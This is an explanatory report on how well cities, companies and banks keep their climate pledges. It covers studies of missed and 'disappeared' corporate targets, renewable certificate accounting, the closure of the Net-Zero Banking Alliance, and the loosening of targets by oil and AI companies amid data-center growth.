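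A later assessment by ACEEE, a group that promotes energy efficiency, was more favorable. *Are U.S. Cities Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions at an Adequate Pace?* (2022) found that 20 of 38 large US cities were on course for cuts by 2050 in line with global benchmarks. The two results are compatible because the earlier assessment compared cities with their own targets, while ACEEE used a common standard. But a city on course for 2050 still has most of its cuts to make, and an early fall in emissions may come from a one-time change such as closing a single coal plant.

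### Grading the plans

In its 2025 stocktake, the Net Zero Tracker assessed the quality of city and regional targets worldwide. It found that 13 of the 337 large cities with net-zero or similar targets (4 percent) met its basic integrity criteria, as did 14 of the 216 states and regions with such targets (6 percent).

These scores are very low, but they rate plans, and a city's emissions can rise or fall regardless of how good its plan is. A city could meet every criterion with a detailed plan that has an interim target and annual reports, yet see its emissions rise by a fifth as its population booms. Another city could fail because it has only a one-sentence target for 2050 and no plan, even though its emissions have fallen by a third since its state capped power plant emissions and the local coal plant closed.

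Without an interim target or regular reports, residents can't tell whether a city is keeping its promise until it is too late to do much about it. Given the low grades, outsiders will have trouble establishing whether the pledges worked in most cities and regions with targets. In the American study, too, missing and outdated inventories were almost as common as missed targets.

### The second federal retreat

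The United States has left the Paris Agreement a second time, and states and cities are again offering to act in the federal government's place. Their main coalition is America Is All In, the successor to "We Are Still In". Its co-chairs are Governors Gavin Newsom of California and JB Pritzker of Illinois, Mayor Justin Bibb of Cleveland, and Gina McCarthy, a former head of EPA. America Is All In counts more than 300 members of Climate Mayors who have agreed to meet the Paris goals, up from 210 in the days after the first withdrawal.

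The scenario that the coalition now promotes relies on federal help, as the most ambitious projection of 2019 did. It comes from a University of Maryland study (2025), which found that the country could still cut emissions by up to 56 percent from 2005 levels by 2035. The scenario requires much more ambitious action by states, cities and businesses, and "renewed federal engagement after 2028".

States and cities have more to make up for than they did in 2017. EPA repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026, and in May it finalized a delay of two to six years in limits on hydrofluorocarbons, the powerful warming gases used in refrigeration. Kolus and colleagues assumed in their projections that the standards for power plants and for methane from oil and gas would also be eliminated. States can replace some of these rules, but only within their own borders.

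Local governments can also obstruct emissions cuts. Kolus and colleagues report that a growing share of counties have laws restricting wind and solar development, and they expect these barriers to matter more as the technology gets cheaper. The laws are binding on developers. Counts of subnational climate action leave out permit refusals, although a county board that rejects a solar farm has more immediate control over emissions than a mayor who signs a declaration.

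The federal government has also stopped publishing its emissions inventory. Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in* that 2025 was the first year since 1997 in which EPA did not release one. The UN climate convention, which Trump has decided to leave, had required the country to compile the inventory. State governments had relied on the federal data for their own reports. Maine's latest report was late as a result, although officials expected to publish it before a legal deadline in December 2026. Melanie Loyzim, the state's environment commissioner, said that the U.S. Climate Alliance and the University of Maryland had helped "backfill that dataset" for every state that needed it (Bangor Daily News, 2026).

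This is probably the clearest case of non-federal bodies taking over work that the federal government had stopped doing. The university published its first national inventory on April 15, 2026, the date on which EPA used to release its own. But Desai and colleagues still relied on statistics from the Energy Information Administration, the Department of Agriculture and other federal agencies, and had to extrapolate some of the figures for 2024. They don't know whether EPA will continue to collect emissions data from individual large facilities. If it stops, researchers will find it harder to check the states' claims, and even harder to check those of the companies that own the facilities.

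## Whether companies meet their emissions targets

Most net-zero deadlines are decades away, so researchers can't yet count how many companies have kept their pledges. But companies were setting smaller emissions targets long before net-zero pledges became common, and many of those targets ended in 2020. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines what happened to them.

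They used data from CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), a nonprofit that sends companies a yearly climate questionnaire. They found 1,041 companies that had reported a target ending in 2020. They left out scope 3 targets, targets that ran for three years or less, and targets that covered only a small part of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. The remaining targets called for an average cut of about 24 percent. The companies' scope 1 emissions in 2020 totaled 2.5 billion tonnes, about 5 percent of the world's annual emissions.

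Of the 1,041 companies, 633 met their targets and 88 failed. The other 320 had targets that "disappeared", meaning the company stopped reporting on the target before it ended and never disclosed whether it had met it. For example, a company might announce a target in 2016, report progress in 2017 and 2018, and then leave it out of every later questionnaire while still answering CDP's other questions.

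Some companies seem to have dropped their targets quietly because they expected to miss them, while others replaced them with more ambitious targets for a later year. On average, the companies whose targets disappeared cut emissions about as fast as those that met their targets, but they were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15 percent of these companies stopped reporting on their targets in 2020.

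Counting only admitted failures can therefore be very misleading. Just two energy companies admitted missing their targets, but about 39 percent of the sector's companies had targets that disappeared.

### Three success rates from the same data

The share of companies that met their targets depends on what one assumes about the 320.

| Calculation | Success rate | What it assumes about the 320 companies |
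|---|---|---|
| 633 of 1,041 | 61% | All of them missed their targets |
| 633 of the 721 with a known outcome | 88% | They did as well as the companies that reported |
| 633 plus an estimated 118, of 1,041 | 72% | 63.2% of them missed their targets |

The share of companies that met their targets is 88 percent if the 320 that stopped reporting succeeded at the same rate as the others, and 61 percent if all 320 failed. Defenders of voluntary targets could truthfully quote the higher figure and critics the lower one, but neither assumption is likely to be right. Some of the 320 did meet their targets, but companies that fell behind had more reason to stop reporting.

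Jiang and colleagues calculated the 63.2 percent in the last row by comparing the disappeared absolute targets, which call for a cut in total tonnes, with the emissions each company disclosed for 2020. They could not do the same for intensity targets because they lacked the companies' output and sales figures.

Applying the 63.2 percent to all 320 companies assumes that intensity targets failed just as often. They may have failed less, because a growing company can meet an intensity target while its emissions rise. But the pandemic reduced many companies' sales in 2020, which could have raised emissions per dollar. Each 10-point change in the assumed failure rate moves the overall success rate by only about 3 points.

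So 72 percent is the most reasonable of the three figures, but it is probably still too favorable to the companies. They reported their own progress, and a company that said it had reached its target in 2018 counts as a success even if its emissions later rose. A company with several targets also counts as a success if it met one and silently dropped another. The sample leaves out companies that stopped answering CDP, and those it includes had better environmental records than other companies that report to CDP. The pandemic also lowered many companies' emissions in the target year. On the other hand, a company that got 95 percent of the way to its target counts as a failure.

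### What a missed target costs a company

Companies rarely publicized their failures, and investors and customers can't punish a failure they don't know about. All twelve companies that issued press releases about the outcome of their 2020 targets had met them. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed. Only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure, and only 16 used plain words such as "missed". Journalists covered three of the 88 failures. They covered none of the 320 cases in which a company stopped mentioning its target, which is less surprising because there was no event to report.

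Jiang and colleagues first checked whether investors reacted when companies missed their targets. They measured share returns and trading volume in the days around October 11, 2021, when CDP gave investors the 2020 results, and around the publication of companies' own reports and any news articles. They found no significant reaction to the targets' outcomes.

They then looked at three slower kinds of penalty: environmental proposals from shareholders (for US companies only), the tone of media coverage, and environmental scores from rating agencies. For each, they compared the change among companies that missed their targets with the change among companies that met them. Again they found no significant penalty on average, except that companies that missed *unambitious* targets got lower environmental scores from the rating agency MSCI.

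Investors might have reacted earlier, when progress reports showed that a company was behind. They might also have forgiven companies that missed targets because of the pandemic or because the targets were ambitious, or ignored targets in industries where emissions hardly matter. Further tests did not support any of these explanations.

But these results don't prove that failure has no consequences. Only 88 companies failed, so a small penalty would be hard to detect. The data on ratings and media tone end in 2021, soon after the outcomes became public, so they would miss later reactions, such as a customer switching suppliers in 2023.

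After companies announced their targets, their environmental scores and the long-term tone of their media coverage improved significantly, though their share prices did not react. Journalists covered the announcements of 89 companies but the outcomes of only 51. A company could therefore expect to benefit from announcing a target and, on average, to face no detectable penalty for missing it.

More publicity might put pressure on companies that miss their targets, as two of the three failures that made the news suggest. Over roughly two weeks around an article about each company's missed target, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8 percent and FedEx's fell 4.2 percent, relative to what the market would predict. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't establish that the articles caused the declines or the proposals. Jiang and colleagues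 worry that public criticism may fall mainly on honest companies, because all three companies in the news had admitted the failure in their own reports. FedEx's candor was also useful to others. It had explained that sustainable aviation fuel was in short supply, and several trade articles then examined the problem.

If companies are rewarded for announcing targets and not penalized for missing them, even those that don't intend to do much have a reason to make promises. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental records beforehand. They read this as a sign that companies had noticed the lack of accountability. A more innocent explanation is that the best performers set targets first, and weaker companies would have joined later whether or not failures were penalized.

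### More targets disappeared where the rules were stricter

Companies based in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure achieved their targets less often than companies elsewhere, and so did companies in countries with a carbon price. In both cases, the main reason was that more of their targets disappeared.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies in countries with stricter rules may be under more pressure to meet their targets, so dropping a target does them less harm than being seen to miss it. Another possibility is that companies in countries with weaker rules apply looser standards when they claim success. In that case, companies in the stricter countries would be reporting more honestly, not performing worse.

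These are simple comparisons between groups of countries that differ in many other ways, so they don't show that disclosure laws or carbon prices made companies fail. The disclosure laws also may not have required companies to report on their targets. A company can publish its emissions as required and still never mention a target it set five years ago. To prevent targets from disappearing, a law would have to require companies to report the outcome of every target they announced, including those they later replaced. The SEC's climate disclosure rule, which the commission has stopped defending, would have required regular updates on certain targets.

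Companies whose emissions got more media attention met their targets more often, and fewer of their targets disappeared. In countries with more press freedom, fewer targets failed or disappeared. Attentive reporters may make companies more careful, but companies with good news may also attract more attention.

### Targets that are still running

For targets with later deadlines, the available evidence measures progress. In 2025, 84 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target, according to July 2026 Conference Board research summarized on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Among those with scope 1 targets, 58 percent reported flat or rising scope 1 emissions between 2021 and 2025. The equivalent figures were 40 percent for scope 2 and 62 percent for scope 3.

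The Conference Board describes these targets as "at risk", which is not the same as missed. A cement company that promised in 2015 to halve its emissions by 2030 might have cut them by 40 percent by 2021 and kept them at that level since. It would count as at risk, even though steady progress would have required a cut of only 33 percent by 2025. A competitor that promised to halve its emissions between 2020 and 2030, but has cut them by only 5 percent since 2021, would be far behind schedule and still not count as at risk.

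Many companies were still recovering from the pandemic in 2021, the starting year, so their emissions that year may have been unusually low. Still, 2030 is only about three years away, and a company that hasn't begun to replace its furnaces or trucks is running out of time. Only 24 percent of the companies' sustainability executives who were polled were confident of meeting most of their goals.

A 2025 review of CDP disclosures by the accounting firm PwC, cited by the Net Zero Tracker, gave a more optimistic estimate that two-thirds of companies were on track. PwC looked at companies around the world that had chosen to report to CDP, while the Conference Board looked at large American companies. The two also measured different things, since a company can be on track overall without having cut its emissions since 2021.

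Companies can also improve their record by changing the target. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) introduced a database of targets from the public reports of companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the US stock market by value. According to Market Business News' *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines*, 83 percent of companies that had announced an emissions target revised it before the target year. About 42 percent of the revisions lowered the target's ambition, 15 percent raised it, and 44 percent left it unchanged. A company that promises a 40 percent cut, lowers its target to 25 percent and then delivers 26 percent can say that it beat its goal, and a researcher who sees only the final target will count it as a success.

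### Kept promises that would still not be enough

A company can meet its target without doing much if the target is weak. In 2025, only 90 of the 1,245 large companies with net-zero or similar targets met all of the Net Zero Tracker's basic integrity criteria, which it took from the UN expert group and similar bodies. Most of the companies had interim targets and published annual reports, but many covered only carbon dioxide, left out scope 3, or didn't explain how they would use carbon credits. By November 2026, according to the Net Zero Tracker, the share that met all the criteria had risen from 7 to 11 percent, and the share with a plan for reaching their targets had risen from 69 to 78 percent. As with cities, a company that meets all the criteria can still miss its target.

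The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, by NewClimate Institute and the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, examines fewer companies in more detail. Its 2024 edition covered 51 of the world's largest, which reported 8.8 billion tonnes of emissions in 2022, about 16 percent of the global total. (Some of those tonnes are probably counted twice, since one company's scope 3 emissions can be another's scope 1.) The companies' plans amounted to a median cut of about 30 percent by 2030, according to Trellis' *Steeper corporate emissions cuts needed by 2030 to keep Paris Agreement alive*. The Monitor put the minimum cut for limiting warming to 1.5°C at 43 percent, so the median company would fall about 13 percentage points short even if every company carried out its plan in full.

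The 2025 edition assessed 20 companies in technology, fashion, food and cars. Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025) reported that none of them received even the middle grade for its climate strategy. Both organizations campaign for stricter rules, and their grades involve judgment, but some of the problems are easy to check. Shein's target, which SBTi validated, allows the fashion company to more than double its emissions between 2021 and 2030, according to NewClimate Institute.

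### How reported cuts can exceed real ones

Companies have made their clearest progress on purchased electricity (scope 2), but part of that progress comes from accounting. Among S&P 500 companies, median scope 2 emissions fell about 59 percent from 2021 to 2025 under the market-based method, which reflects energy contracts, but only about 39 percent under the location-based method, which reflects the local grid. According to the Harvard forum's summary, NVIDIA and T-Mobile reported zero market-based emissions in 2025 despite substantial location-based emissions.

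Part of the gap comes from renewable energy certificates. The owner of a wind farm gets one certificate for every megawatt-hour the farm generates and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. The buyer can then claim to have used the renewable power.

A software company, for example, uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. It buys 100,000 certificates from a wind farm that opened ten years ago, and its market-based emissions fall to zero. But the wind farm generates no more power than before, and the gas plants on the grid burn just as much gas. Over the next four years, the company's electricity use grows by a quarter while the grid gets 10 percent cleaner. Its location-based emissions rise to 45,000 tonnes, but it increases its annual purchase to 125,000 certificates and still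 reports market-based emissions of zero.

Buying certificates would help the climate if the income persuaded someone to build another wind farm. According to Trellis, the Monitor's researchers think certificates bought on their own generally don't add renewable capacity, whereas a long-term contract to buy power from a planned wind farm can help its developer get a loan. Both purchases can reduce a company's market-based emissions by the same amount, so readers can't tell from that figure which kind the company made. The GHG Protocol, which writes the accounting rules, has proposed requiring better evidence that clean power matches a company's consumption by time and place. Companies that buy certificates once a year to cover all their electricity might then have to report higher emissions.

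The location-based figure doesn't measure a company's own effort either. Like a city's inventory, it falls when the local utility closes a coal plant.

Scope 1 emissions are harder to reduce on paper, but a company can do it by selling a factory, or it can lower its emissions per dollar of revenue by raising prices. Aggregate figures can mislead too. Between 2021 and 2025, median scope 1 emissions fell 41 percent in the Russell 3000 but did not change in the S&P 500. If many small companies published emissions for the first time in those years, the Russell 3000's median could have fallen without any company burning less fuel.

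### Do companies with targets cut more than those without?

Even a real cut in emissions doesn't show that the target caused it. Companies choose whether to set a target, and those that already expect their emissions to fall risk the least by promising a cut. A railway that is about to replace its diesel locomotives with electric ones can safely announce a target, while one that can't afford new locomotives probably won't set one. Five years later, the first railway will have cut its emissions more, but the difference may be due entirely to this selection rather than to the target.

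Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, tried to remove this problem. They started with about 2,000 companies, mostly large ones in high-emitting industries. They matched companies that adopted a long-term net-zero target with companies that didn't but had looked similar beforehand, then compared how the two groups' emissions changed after the pledges. Their main emissions data covered about 1,600 companies from 2015 to 2023.

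They found little evidence of large or immediate cuts, although emissions tended to fall more among the adopters. According to the blog klementoninvesting, their charts show emissions about 15 percent lower three years after a pledge. That would be a considerable cut if the pledge caused it, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data can't distinguish it from no effect. Most of the pledges were only a few years old when the data ended, so a slow effect would have had little time to appear.

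Companies' management practices changed somewhat more clearly. Companies that adopted a target improved on some of the more demanding practices, but these improvements often began shortly before the pledge. Companies with stronger climate management were also more likely to adopt a target. This suggests that companies often make a pledge because they have already begun to take climate change more seriously. The pledge might then help sustain that effort, or it might only make it public.

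According to Dietz and Hastreiter's review, earlier research gives a similar picture. Acharya and colleagues found in 2025 that companies with net-zero pledges tend to emit less, but they compared different companies at the same time, so the result could reflect which companies choose to make pledges. Bolton and Kacperczyk and several other teams followed companies before and after they joined SBTi. They found that companies that joined differed substantially from those that did not, and that joining had only a limited average effect in the short term. However, some older studies of short- and medium-term targets found that companies were more likely to meet demanding targets, or to cut emissions after setting them. This fits with Jiang and colleagues' finding that ambitious targets were no more likely to fail. Companies may set ambitious targets only when they already know how to meet them.

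A company that makes no early cuts may still be acting in good faith. It might reasonably be waiting for cheaper technology, or for governments to show that they are serious about climate policy. But waiting harms the climate even if the company reaches net zero on time, because warming depends on total carbon emitted. A company that emits 100,000 tonnes a year and cuts its emissions in a straight line to zero over 25 years emits 1.25 million tonnes in total. If it makes no cuts for ten years and then cuts in a straight line to zero over the next fifteen, it emits 1.75 million tonnes, or 40 percent more.

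Government policy makes it even harder to isolate the effect of a pledge. Aldy and colleagues describe two companies that are identical except that one has to pay a carbon price. Suppose each initially emits 100,000 tonnes. The first cuts its emissions to 70,000 tonnes because further cuts would cost more than paying the carbon price. The second pays no carbon price but promises its customers a 30 percent cut and delivers it. A researcher who overlooks the carbon price will see that the company with a target cut no more than the company without one, and will conclude that targets don't work, even though the target caused the second company's entire cut.

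It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit a pledge for cuts the company would have made anyway. If the first company, which was going to cut its emissions to save money, also announces a 30 percent target, it will meet the target, and its sustainability report can present the cut as voluntary. Aldy and colleagues found that some companies base the carbon price they use in investment decisions on the prices they already face under government policy, so even internal documents might not show whether a company acted voluntarily or to save money.

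Some companies say explicitly that their targets depend on government. Constellation Energy, an American power company, has committed to generating only carbon-free electricity by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements". If that support doesn't arrive, Constellation could keep burning gas after 2040 without breaking its promise.

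## What happened to climate pledges when they became costly

Constellation at least stated its conditions in advance. Most pledges include no such conditions, so when keeping one costs more than expected, the company has to pay the difference, change the pledge or drop it. The Conference Board asked corporate sustainability executives what was likely to make their companies significantly adjust or delay their targets. Fifty-five percent chose capital allocation, cost or return on investment, 45 percent chose changing regulations or disclosure rules, and 37 percent chose the readiness of technology.

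Since 2021, climate pledges have become harder to keep for banks, oil companies and the companies that build AI. Banks in a net-zero alliance came under legal and political attack in the United States. To keep their pledges, oil companies would have had to produce less while their competitors produced more. AI companies needed far more electricity, steel and computer hardware than they had expected when they set their targets.

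### Recalibration, reset and retreat

The Conference Board distinguishes three kinds of target change. A *technical recalibration* updates the baseline, boundary or calculation method but preserves the ambition. A *feasibility reset* changes the date, scope or level of a target because the original assumptions no longer hold. A *strategic retreat* lowers the ambition or removes the target without a credible plan to replace it.

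Suppose a trucking company emits 100,000 tonnes a year and has promised to halve that by 2030. If it discovers that it left a depot out of its emissions inventory, and so raises the baseline to 110,000 tonnes and the target to 55,000, it has recalibrated its pledge. If the electric trucks it ordered are running three years late and it moves the deadline to 2033, it has reset the pledge. If it cancels the order, buys diesel trucks and stops mentioning 2030, it has retreated.

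It can be hard to tell whether a company is revising its target or abandoning it, because a company that no longer wants its target can always say that circumstances have changed. The Conference Board advises companies that reset a target to explain what changed, what remains in place and how they will fund the new plan. Outsiders can use the same points to judge a reset. The trucking company can show them its order for electric trucks, but a company that offers only a later date has given them no reason to believe it will meet the new deadline.

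The three categories leave out a company that keeps its target but stops paying for what it would need to reach it.

### The banking alliance

A bank's pledge mostly covers its "financed emissions", the emissions of the companies it lends to and invests in. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, formed in April 2021 with UN backing, promised to align their lending and investment with net zero by 2050. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) calls it one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks. A new member had to set its first targets within 18 months and, within three years, have targets for all or most of nine high-emitting sectors, such as coal, steel and power generation. A third party had to validate the targets within four years. The alliance could remove a bank that did not report its progress, but it was unclear what would happen to one that reported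 honestly and missed its targets.

By early 2024 the alliance had more than 138 members, with over 40 percent of the world's banking assets. Membership peaked at nearly 150, according to TerraDaily's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

An early dispute was over fossil fuels. Race to Zero, which accredited the alliance's pledges, had set strict criteria for phasing out coal, oil and gas. In September 2022, as Sastry and colleagues recount, the Financial Times reported that US banks were threatening to leave the alliance over the legal risks. Leading members had already resisted the International Energy Agency's net-zero pathway, which would have required them to stop financing new fossil fuel exploration. They preferred one from the UN's scientific panel that had no such requirement.

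By June 2023, Republican attorneys general were invoking antitrust law against the net-zero alliances. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint promise by many banks to lend less to one industry can look like a boycott. A bank could therefore face legal trouble for belonging to an alliance even if it had never refused anyone a loan.

The departures that ended the alliance began in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The six largest US banks left, followed by HSBC, Barclays and Royal Bank of Canada, according to *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* (Gichuki, 2025). The alliance issued more flexible guidance on climate targets in April 2025 (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025), but on August 27 its steering group asked members to vote on replacing the membership organization with published guidance. UNEP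 FI (2025), the UN finance initiative that hosted the alliance, described this as the most appropriate way to keep supporting banks. Members voted in favor, and the alliance closed on October 3, 2025.

Insurance Journal (2025) linked the loss of members to some US lawmakers' allegations that membership breached antitrust rules. ESG Dive (2025) reported that a similar alliance for asset managers suspended its activities shortly after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, left in January 2025.

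A bank can leave a climate alliance and keep its own targets, but Wells Fargo also abandoned its 2030 and 2050 targets for its lending portfolio. It gave client demand as the reason, saying it would "meet clients where they are" on the energy transition.

### Whether member banks had changed their lending

The alliance's closure would matter more if membership had changed what banks did. Sastry and colleagues tested whether it had, using the European Central Bank's credit registry, which covers nearly all bank lending to companies in the euro area. Of the 331 banking groups in the registry, 34 had joined the alliance. These members had average assets of €446 billion, compared with about €30 billion for the others, and lent a larger share of their money to mining, which includes oil and gas extraction.

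Changes in a bank's lending after it joined have to be compared with changes at banks that didn't join, because steelmakers might have wanted fewer loans anyway. Suppose a member bank has targeted the steel sector, and after it joins, its lending to steelmakers falls by 10 percent while its other lending rises by 2 percent. If the same thing happens at a bank outside the alliance, membership made no difference, even though the change looks like divestment. The researchers made this comparison across the whole registry, and in some versions they compared how members and non-members lent to the same company.

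The study found no sign that members had cut lending to the sectors they targeted by more than other banks did, and its estimates rule out, with 95 percent confidence, an additional cut larger than 2.6 percent. Members did not charge polluting companies higher interest rates or expand their financing of renewable power projects any faster than other banks. They also do not appear to have persuaded their borrowers to change. Those borrowers were no more likely to set a target with the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), and their verified emissions in the EU's carbon market did not fall as a result of their banks' membership.

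In an earlier version of the paper, Sastry and colleagues reported that members reduced credit to the sectors they had targeted, but no more than other banks did. A member could therefore have truthfully presented the reduction as progress on its pledge. Members benefited from joining, since their environmental scores from the rating agency MSCI rose by an average of 0.77 points on a ten-point scale.

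The study covers eurozone banks, not the American ones that left first, and only the alliance's first few years, when the 2030 deadlines were still distant. *Walking the Talk?* (2025), which draws on a survey of 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries, is more encouraging. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener lending practices than banks that had not, and the companies they lent to were more likely to make green investments. But banks with greener practices may also be more willing to sign, and executives' descriptions of their practices are weaker evidence than loan records.

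In Europe, then, members had lost very little business because of the pledge by the time the alliance came under attack. Membership itself became a burden, which a bank could avoid by resigning.

### Oil companies

BP's pledge to cut its output by 40 percent by 2030, by contrast, affected the core of its business. According to Gichuki, BP has scrapped that pledge, plans to raise production to 2.5 million barrels a day, and is halving its investment in renewables. This is a strategic retreat, because BP dropped the target and now plans to do the opposite.

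Most corporate climate targets involve making the same product with fewer emissions, but BP had promised to sell less of its product. Competitors could have supplied at least some of the missing oil, so BP would have lost the revenue while global emissions fell by less than its cut implied. A rule that applied to every producer would not have this problem.

Shell expects its fossil fuel output to grow by 1 percent a year through 2030, which is hard to reconcile with a rapid shift away from fossil fuels. But the forecast alone doesn't show whether Shell is keeping its climate pledge, because a company can increase production and still meet an emissions target that covers only its own operations, or only emissions per unit of energy sold.

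Norway's Equinor lowered its 2030 goal for renewable capacity from 16 gigawatts to between 10 and 12, which could be an adjustment to what is feasible if the company funds the smaller amount. But it also dropped a pledge to devote half of its capital spending to low-carbon projects, which looks like a retreat.

### The companies that build AI

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have also made AI safety commitments, so how they handled their climate targets while racing to build data centers is especially relevant to AI. The table uses figures from Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* (2026), Gichuki and the Conference Board. Microsoft's figures are for its 2025 fiscal year.

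| Company | Main target | Emissions in 2025 | Electricity in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Net zero by 2030 | Up 18% | Use up 37% |
| Microsoft | Carbon negative by 2030 | Up 25% | Use up 24% |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | Up 16% | Scope 2 emissions up 34% |

Google's emissions are now 81 percent above their 2019 baseline, ESG Dive reported. The company would have to cut them by about 45 percent to return to that level, let alone reach net zero. Its electricity use grew by a record amount, but emissions from its own operations and purchased power fell because it bought so much clean energy. Its total emissions rose because of its supply chain, which includes the computing hardware, steel and concrete used in data centers.

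Google estimates that its 2025 footprint would have been five times larger without its efforts to reduce it. The estimate depends on Google's own assumptions about what it would have done otherwise, and even if it is correct, Google could still miss its target by a wide margin.

Google and JBS have both played down their net-zero pledges, which leaves them less to explain if they miss their targets. Google has kept its target date, but in 2025 it moved the pledge off its main sustainability page while still calling it an "ambition" elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google quietly removes net zero carbon goal from website*. In 2026, Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* described its climate goals as "moonshots" that had been "intentionally aspirational" from the start. JBS, the Brazilian meatpacker, went much further and said its 2040 net-zero pledge was "never a promise".

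Google also changed the boundary of its target in 2024 to exclude some scope 3 activities. Google (2025) said this followed SBTi's guidelines, which would make it a technical adjustment. But excluding emissions makes a target easier to reach, so readers need to know how much Google left out.

Microsoft promised in 2020 to be "carbon negative" by 2030, which means removing more carbon than it emits. Its emissions instead rose from about 13 million tonnes in 2020 to 16.21 million in fiscal 2024 and 20.29 million in fiscal 2025, according to Facilities Dive (2026). *Responsibly building the AI future* (Smith and Nakagawa, 2026) attributes the latest increase mainly to the company building more data centers and pausing its use of "unbundled" renewable certificates, which often add no new wind or solar power.

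The second reason explains much of the jump. Scope 2 went from nearly 2 percent of Microsoft's emissions to 13 percent. Without scope 2, the total rose by only about 10 percent. Microsoft's record looks worse partly because the company stopped using an accounting method that had made it look better. This change is also a technical recalibration, but it makes the target harder to reach.

Microsoft's carbon removal purchases are a less favorable sign. The removals it contracted in 2025 should total more than 45 million tonnes over three decades, or about 1.5 million tonnes a year, less than a tenth of its current emissions. It would need to buy much more to become carbon negative. But it bought about 80 percent less in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, according to BloombergNEF figures in NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Cuts Purchases Of Carbon Removals By 80% Amid AI Push* (2026).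 A few large deals can greatly change half-year totals, and Microsoft still accounted for almost half of the voluntary market.

In April, Microsoft staff told some project developers that carbon removal purchases were on hold, and in one case gave financial reasons, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026). The company replied that its removal program had not ended, and later that any adjustments were not "a change in ambition". It has kept its target but is buying less of the carbon removal it needs to meet it. The Spokesman-Review's *In the AI race, Microsoft’s emissions jump* (2026) reported that the company also planned to spend a record $180 billion on capital projects this year. If money was the reason for the pause, the decision reflected Microsoft's priorities more than what it could afford.

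Microsoft may also delay or abandon a separate 2030 target to match its electricity use with renewable power every hour. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Talks to Ax Energy Pledge Amid Data Center Boom* (2026) reported in May, again citing unnamed sources, that the company was considering this. Marsh and Ford (2026), in *Microsoft May Abandon Its Clean Energy Powered Data Centre Targets*, added that Microsoft had made no final decision. A spokesperson said that Microsoft was looking for ways to maintain its *annual* matching goal, which is much easier to meet because extra solar power bought at noon in June can offset gas power used at midnight in December.

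Meta gave up a stricter commitment and kept an easier one. In July 2026 it confirmed that it had left RE100, a group of companies that promise to use only renewable electricity. RE100's organizers said Meta no longer met the criteria because of its investments in new gas power. Meta's deals with utilities include ten gas plants for one data center in Louisiana, according to The Straits Times' *Meta quits clean energy pledge amid gas-powered data centre push*. Meta said it still aims to match its electricity use with clean energy, as it has done on an annual basis since 2020.

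Data centers were a major reason for the rise in Amazon's scope 2 emissions. Because Amazon's net-zero deadline is ten years later than Google's, it can let emissions grow for several more years before anyone can say that the target is out of reach.

| Company | What it did | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Dropped its 2030 and 2050 lending targets | Strategic retreat |
| BP | Scrapped its promised output cut and plans to grow | Strategic retreat |
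| Shell | Plans to increase output | Unclear from output alone |
| Equinor | Lowered its renewables goal | Feasibility reset, if it funds the new goal |
| Google | Excluded some scope 3 emissions | Technical recalibration |
| Google | Began calling its targets "moonshots" | Softer wording, same date |
| Microsoft | Paused its use of unbundled certificates | Technical recalibration, making the target harder |
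| Microsoft | Bought far fewer carbon removals | Same target, less spending on it |
| Meta | Left RE100 but kept its annual goal | Strategic retreat from the stricter pledge |
| Amazon | Kept its 2040 date as emissions rose | None |

### Companies that kept or raised their targets

These prominent companies are not typical. Gichuki counts 10,949 companies with targets under SBTi by mid-2025, up from 4,200 in 2023. The 2025 figure probably includes companies that had only committed to set a target, since SBTi had validated fewer than 10,000 companies' targets by the end of that year. The share of listed companies with validated targets rose from 9.3 to 14.2 percent in a year. In PwC's review of more than 4,000 companies that report to CDP, 37 percent had raised their ambition, 47 percent had kept it the same and 16 percent had scaled it back.

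However, these figures give a small software company the same weight as BP, and a target adopted in 2025 has hardly had time to become expensive. Among the large companies the Net Zero Tracker follows, the number with net-zero or similar targets has barely changed since September 2025.

Some companies did spend heavily to keep a promise. Microsoft met its target of matching all of its 2025 electricity use with renewable energy. It had contracted about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 26 countries, and 19 gigawatts were operating, according to PV Tech's *Technical realities could ‘potentially undermine’ Microsoft’s 100% renewables boast* (2026). More than 90 percent of the renewable energy it counted came from long-term contracts, generally for new projects that needed its support. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) reported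 that Google contracted a record 12 gigawatts of clean energy in 2025 and bought a renewable energy developer for $4.75 billion. In finance, the Dutch bank ING provided €68 billion of sustainable finance in the first half of 2025, 19 percent more than a year earlier.

### Why some pledges held

Most of the pledges that held allowed companies to keep growing. If Microsoft uses more electricity, it can still meet an annual matching target by buying more renewable power. This costs more, but Microsoft can keep building data centers. BP's output cut and RE100's rules on gas would have required companies to turn down business or build more slowly, and Race to Zero's criteria would have done the same to banks. A competitor without such a pledge could have taken that business.

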